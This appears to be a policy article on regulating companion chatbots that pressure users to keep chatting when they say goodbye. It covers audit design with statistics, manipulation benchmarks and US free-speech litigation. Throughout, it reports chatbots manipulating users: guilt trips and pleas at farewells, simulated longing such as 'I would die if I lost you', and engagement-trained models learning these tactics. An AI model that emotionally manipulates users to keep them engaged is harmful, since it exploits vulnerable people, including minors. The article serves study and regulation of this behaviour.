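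For teenagers, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats is the most relevant case. The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025 and said it would limit teenagers to two hours a day, then lower the limit until the chats ended on 25 November (Fortune, 2025). A bioethics professor at Berkeley still feared that some young people might harm themselves, and asked California to issue a public warning (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). There seems to be no published study of what happened to the teenagers who lost access. In the Reddit posts, one user described losing access, as a minor, to an app they had relied on to manage their mental health, and others asked for time to adjust.

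Losing access to a chatbot isn't always harmful. Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and they became slightly less lonely. But these people had agreed to stop, knew when the ban would end, and mostly used chatbots for work. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), there is still little research on how people experience the loss of an AI companion.

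These cases are a reason to be careful when withdrawing a companion or changing its personality, but a much weaker reason to keep the tactics. Replika users lost a form of intimacy and felt that a partner had rejected them. A user whose app drops its streak counter or stops sending unrequested notifications still has the same character with the same memories, so operators could remove those features immediately.

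Changes to how the character talks need more thought, because an operator that removes simulated longing by making every reply cold could repeat Luka's mistake. A careful rule would require the character to stay friendly and the operator to explain the change itself, not through the character, before making it. Letting minors switch back would defeat the purpose of the rule, so for them it would have to rely more on advance notice.

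When a companion has to be shut down, users need time and a clear ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies face few requirements to help users through the loss. China's new rules require providers to announce when a service will stop and to let users copy and delete their chat data, according to a summary by GMT8 Press. Doubao and Qwen gave ten days' notice, which suggests that a rule should also set a minimum notice period. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recommends making the ending explicit, so that users aren't left wondering whether the companion will return, and using design that steers them towards human contact.

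Reducing daily limits over several weeks, as Character.AI did, seems sensible for most minors attached to a chatbot. The exit rules would matter even more during those weeks, because messages about the character's coming disappearance could easily turn into pleas to stay. But if a chatbot is encouraging a user to harm themselves, the operator should end those conversations immediately and put the user in touch with a person who can help.

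## Can such rules be enforced and defended in court?

A rule against exit pressure is useful only if an authority can show that an app broke it. Some tactics are easy to document, since an investigator can photograph a notification, read a streak counter or note the price of a card draw. Generated replies are harder to document because the app may answer the same goodbye with a guilt trip one day and a friendly goodnight the next. A single screenshot shows that the app can produce a guilt trip, but not how often it does.

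### Auditing goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues showed that researchers can measure farewell replies from outside the company. Their simulated users were all newcomers, though, and a regulator would also need to know how an app treats minors and long-standing users. An audit for legal purposes could work like this:

1. Investigators open several hundred accounts in the ordinary app. Some give their age as 15 and some as 30. Others claim to be 19 but mention ninth-grade homework, to test whether the operator acts when it has reason to believe a user is a minor.
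2. Software plays the users from fixed scripts. Some say goodbye on the first day and others after three weeks of daily chats.
3. Each user says goodbye in one of several set ways, and repeats it if the chatbot tries to continue.
4. Two people code each reply against a written definition of pressure, without knowing which app it came from or what age the user gave. A third settles disagreements.
5. The authority compares the result with a threshold that it published in advance.

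The coders' agreement also needs checking. If two coders each mark 10% of replies as pressure, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, and an operator's lawyer would attack a score that low.

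### How many goodbyes are enough?

Suppose a chatbot pressures users to stay after 74 of 200 farewells (37%), which is close to the rate De Freitas and colleagues found. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p in a sample of n is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here runs from about 30% to 44%, so the operator can't plausibly attribute the result to chance.

It takes more replies to show that a chatbot rarely pressures users to stay. If none of 300 farewells draws pressure, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no pressure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even a rate just below 1% may not be negligible. At 1%, a teenager who says goodnight every evening for 30 days has about a 26% chance of getting at least one guilt trip.

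With a threshold of 1%, an app that pressured users in none of 300 farewells would pass. An app that did so in 12 would fail, because the interval for its true rate runs from about 2% to 7%. A count of three would be inconclusive, since the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, and the authority would have to test more. A threshold of zero would work badly, because almost any model will fail eventually if someone tests it long enough, and the people coding the farewells make mistakes.

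These figures assume that the replies are independent. Ten goodbyes from one account give less information than one from each of ten accounts, because a character that pleads once will probably plead again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per account and ρ is the correlation between replies from the same account. With ten goodbyes per account and ρ = 0.2, 300 replies give as much information as about 107 independent ones, and a clean result shows only that the rate is probably below 3%.

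An operator could also learn to recognise test accounts, or change the model after the audit. To guard against both, an auditor could draw a random sample of real goodbyes from the operator's records. That would be better evidence, but strangers would be reading children's private conversations, so the auditor should see only the goodbye and the few messages around it.

### Published tests

Researchers have built general tests that a developer can run before releasing a model. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including attempts to foster a false sense of friendship. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts about companionship and sorts the replies by whether they reinforce companionship or maintain boundaries. Reinforcing replies were much more common in the models tested.

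Neither tests whether an app broke a law on goodbyes. Both mostly examine a model's reply to a single message, whereas exit pressure depends on the earlier messages too. INTIMA's "reinforcing" category also includes ordinary warmth, which most of the new laws allow.

HumaneBench, a newer test from the group Building Humane Technology, runs each model with its normal settings and again with an instruction to disregard the user's well-being. Many models behaved much worse with that instruction. A good score for the underlying model is therefore weak evidence of how a companion app that gives the model its own instructions will behave, so a regulator has to test the finished app.

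### Intent, output or training?

Lawmakers also have to decide what the authority must prove. Some clauses, such as Oregon's ban on reward systems, depend on intent. An internal email could prove intent, but there may be no such email if the model learned the behaviour through engagement training.

A standard based on output avoids this problem, since an audit can measure what users receive. No operator can guarantee every sentence, so most state laws ask for "reasonable measures" to prevent the forbidden replies. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Connecticut instead forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Because language models can produce almost any sentence, that test, read literally, could prohibit an app that pleads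 with users to stay once in 10,000 goodbyes, and no audit could show that the app complied.

A third option is to regulate what the company trains the model to do. A law could forbid companies from scoring replies to a goodbye by whether the user sends another message, as Chai's simplest scoring did. An inspector could then check the training code without judging the tone of the replies. But training on other targets, such as subscription renewals or the number of users active after 30 days, might also produce a model that tries to keep users talking after a goodbye. An operator that rents its model from another company may not know how that company trained it.

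The chatbot's output seems the best basis for deciding whether an operator broke the rule, because it is what reaches the user. Training records would be more useful for deciding the size of the penalty and what the company has to fix. An operator that rewarded its model for keeping people from leaving should find it hard to argue that it took reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from doing so.

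### Are the terms too vague to test?

American courts can block a law if people can't tell what it forbids. The libertarian Reason Foundation argued in its testimony, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), that the state's bill would make compliance "a guessing game". It objected that the bill didn't define "suggestive dialogue" or "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment", so courts would have to argue about tone, context and intent. It wanted objective, testable requirements, such as telling users that the chatbot isn't human.

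New York's law has attracted similar criticism. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of its categories raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

A court can block a dark-pattern rule for being too vague. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's online services, restricts dark patterns. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses that has challenged many state internet laws, challenged this one too. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the dark-pattern restriction probably too vague to enforce (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026), as Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, the court objected only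 to particular terms, and California could fix the problem by redrafting them. EPIC supports such laws, but its point is fair, because the court did not hold that a state can never ban manipulative design.

The criticism applies to some items on Washington's list more than others. "Excessive praise" is vague, since a teenager who has just passed an exam may deserve a lot of praise. The clause on goodbyes is much clearer, because it applies only when the user wants to leave and names the kinds of reply it bars. Researchers could test this by having trained coders read the same replies. If the coders can't agree on which replies contain excessive praise, an operator can't reasonably be expected to identify them either.

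### Is chatbot output speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, but nobody knows yet how far it protects a chatbot's replies. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The chats, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, included the line "I would die if I lost you", an example of simulated longing.

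On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims in the lawsuit against Character AI, including product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasizes the words "at this stage". She postponed the question, although headlines suggested that she had decided it.

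She also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. This holding may matter more in the long run, because a reader's right to receive words need not depend on whether their source has a mind. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the order, and none appears to have decided the question in another case since.

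There are serious arguments on both sides of whether chatbot output is protected speech. TLPC (2025), a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in the case that a model's output shouldn't count as speech because it lacks human intent and comes from statistical methods. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without protection, governments could restrict the viewpoints people get from chatbots. If a state could freely ban chatbot messages that express sadness, it could also ban messages that criticize the governor. For that reason, courts will probably give chatbot output at least some protection, and lawmakers would be unwise to rely on it having none.

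### Why some limits are easier to defend

If chatbot output is speech, the outcome depends largely on how closely a court examines the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 243 sets out the main levels of scrutiny. A law is "content based" if officials have to examine what a message says to know whether it broke the law. Such a law faces strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means of achieving it, and few laws survive this test. A law that applies regardless of what the message says faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires a significant purpose and doesn't allow the law to restrict much more speech than necessary. Commercial speech such as advertising gets weaker protection too, and rules on ordinary business conduct get very little scrutiny.

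| Rule | What an official has to examine | Likely level of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications off by default | Whether the app sent one | Intermediate |
| Limit on paid random draws | How the app sells them | Low, if the court treats the draw as a sale |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Whether the notice appears | Fairly low, if the notice is factual |
| Ban on expressing sadness at a goodbye | What the chatbot wrote | Strict, if the output is speech |

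The notification rule has good precedents. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make a company stop mailing them adverts. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the national do-not-call registry, which works much like self-exclusion from sales calls. Both measures protect a person's choice not to hear from someone. California's default fits this pattern better than Washington's clause, which depends on the message's content.

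A ban on chatbots expressing sadness when users say goodbye is harder to defend, because it would allow "Sleep well" but not "I'll be lonely", and these replies differ only in meaning. New York's law calls what it bans "design features", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). That label may help defend rules on features such as memory limits. It probably won't help much with rules on flattery or emotional appeals, since the attorney general would still have to read the replies.

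The state would then need evidence of harm, which is the weakest part of its case. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed correlation and did not prove that the games caused harm. The evidence on exit pressure is better in one respect, since experiments show that the pressure causes adults to stay longer, but nobody has shown that it harms children.

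A state could reply that the plea is a sales technique, since the company profits when the user stays, and that a narrow rule triggered only by a goodbye leaves the chatbot free to say almost anything else. It could also argue that a false claim made to keep a customer has little protection. These arguments are reasonable, but a judge would have to accept that an intimate conversation is commercial speech. Even a clause on unpredictable rewards can raise a free-speech issue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the ban in SB 243 restricted speech because the same clause covered "encouraging" engagement, and argued that strict scrutiny should apply.

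### What courts have done with similar laws

Courts have ruled mainly on social media, and the results vary by place and by feature.

| Law | Main rule at issue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | Limits on addictive feeds for minors | Appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 |
| California, Age-Appropriate Design Code | Ban on certain dark patterns | Blocked as probably too vague, March 2026 |
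| Virginia | One-hour daily default for under-16s | Judge blocked it in February 2026 while the case continues |
| Ohio | Parental consent for children's accounts | Appeals court ruled for the state in June 2026 |
| Colorado | Warning labels for minors | Judge blocked it in 2025, and the state appealed |
| Arkansas, Act 900 | No notifications during set hours | NetChoice has asked a judge to block it |

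The California feed decision, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), is the most encouraging for regulators. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the state in the design-code case, says in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has largely rejected the industry's attacks on two major California laws. But in the feed decision, the court blocked a rule that hid "like" counts from minors by default. A streak counter also shows the user a number, so a company could use that part of the ruling against a ban on streaks.

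Limits on notifications are also open to legal challenge. In December 2024 the trial judge in the SB 976 case blocked the law's limits on notifications at night and during school hours, partly because other kinds of apps could still send notifications at those times. A law that covers only companion chatbots would be open to the same objection. The state would need to explain why a message from a character is different from one about a football score. It could plausibly point to simulated affection, but the court would then have to consider what the message says again. In Arkansas, NetChoice argues that blocking all notifications during set hours is itself a sweeping restriction on speech.

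*A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* (Kalau, 2026) reports that the judge thought NetChoice was likely to win on free-speech grounds. California's new daily time limits on chatbots may be vulnerable to the same argument. The Ohio ruling, by contrast, supports regulation. *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis) attacks that ruling for accepting a "moral panic" about social media, and connects it to a 2025 Supreme Court decision that allowed age checks on pornography sites. New York can cite the Supreme Court decision to defend its own age checks, although most chatbot conversations aren't pornographic.

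States can sometimes get limits through a settlement, without a court ruling. In August 2026, 52 attorneys general announced a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, limit teenagers' notifications and daily use, and accept an independent auditor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Kentucky has sued Character.AI's developer, partly over the chatbot's human-like design. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. A settlement there could limit how the chatbot pressures users to stay when they try to leave, and it would bind the company even if a law with the same terms might fail in court.

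### Challenges to the chatbot laws

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block the companion-chatbot laws of Washington, Oregon, California or New York. But NetChoice has challenged related laws. On 13 November it sued over New York's warning labels for social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The same month it challenged New York's law on addictive feeds and a Vermont law on children's online services (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

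Lawsuits may still come, because three of the four laws start on 1 January and companies often sue shortly before a law takes effect. NetChoice (2026), for example, filed its complaint against a Nebraska social media law in May, less than two months before the start date. New York's law is the most likely target, because it restricts the most speech and applies to adults who refuse an age check. FIRE, a free-speech group, has already argued against other New York chatbot bills, saying they would let the government punish speech it considers misleading or harmful.

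Challengers may also have new support from the Supreme Court. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which concerned a therapist's conversations with minors, the court wrote that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". NetChoice quotes the line in its complaint against Minnesota's warning labels.

The nearest existing case is a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a Minnesota law that allows fines for technology companies whose products let users create nude images of real people. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge declined to pause the law while the case continues. This shows that a court won't automatically suspend a limit on what an AI system produces. Unlike a chatbot's clingy goodbye, however, fake nudes injure an identifiable person.

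A company that wants a court to strike down a whole law also has to show that more than a few of the law's applications are unconstitutional. NetChoice failed to meet that standard for parts of California's design code. Some companies may therefore wait until a state acts against them and then argue about particular chatbot replies.

### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but it hasn't done so for companion chatbots, and President Trump can't do it alone. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and called for a national law that would replace them but leave states' child-safety rules in place. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

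Several proposals followed in 2026:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The same month, the White House offered to support federal online-safety laws and age verification in exchange for preemption, as Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, describes.
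- In October, the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft bill on the safety of the most advanced models. It would preempt some state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The one they name concerns catastrophic risks, not companions, and Anthropic has said it will revise the preemption wording.

None of these has become law. A separate bill, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April and which also hasn't passed, would let parents turn off a chatbot's rewards and push notifications, Ambrose notes. If Congress adopted that approach and preempted stricter state rules, parents would have to turn off features that Oregon and California restrict by default.

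Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, but their plans for AI are still unclear. Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Operators therefore have little reason to expect a federal law before the state rules start.
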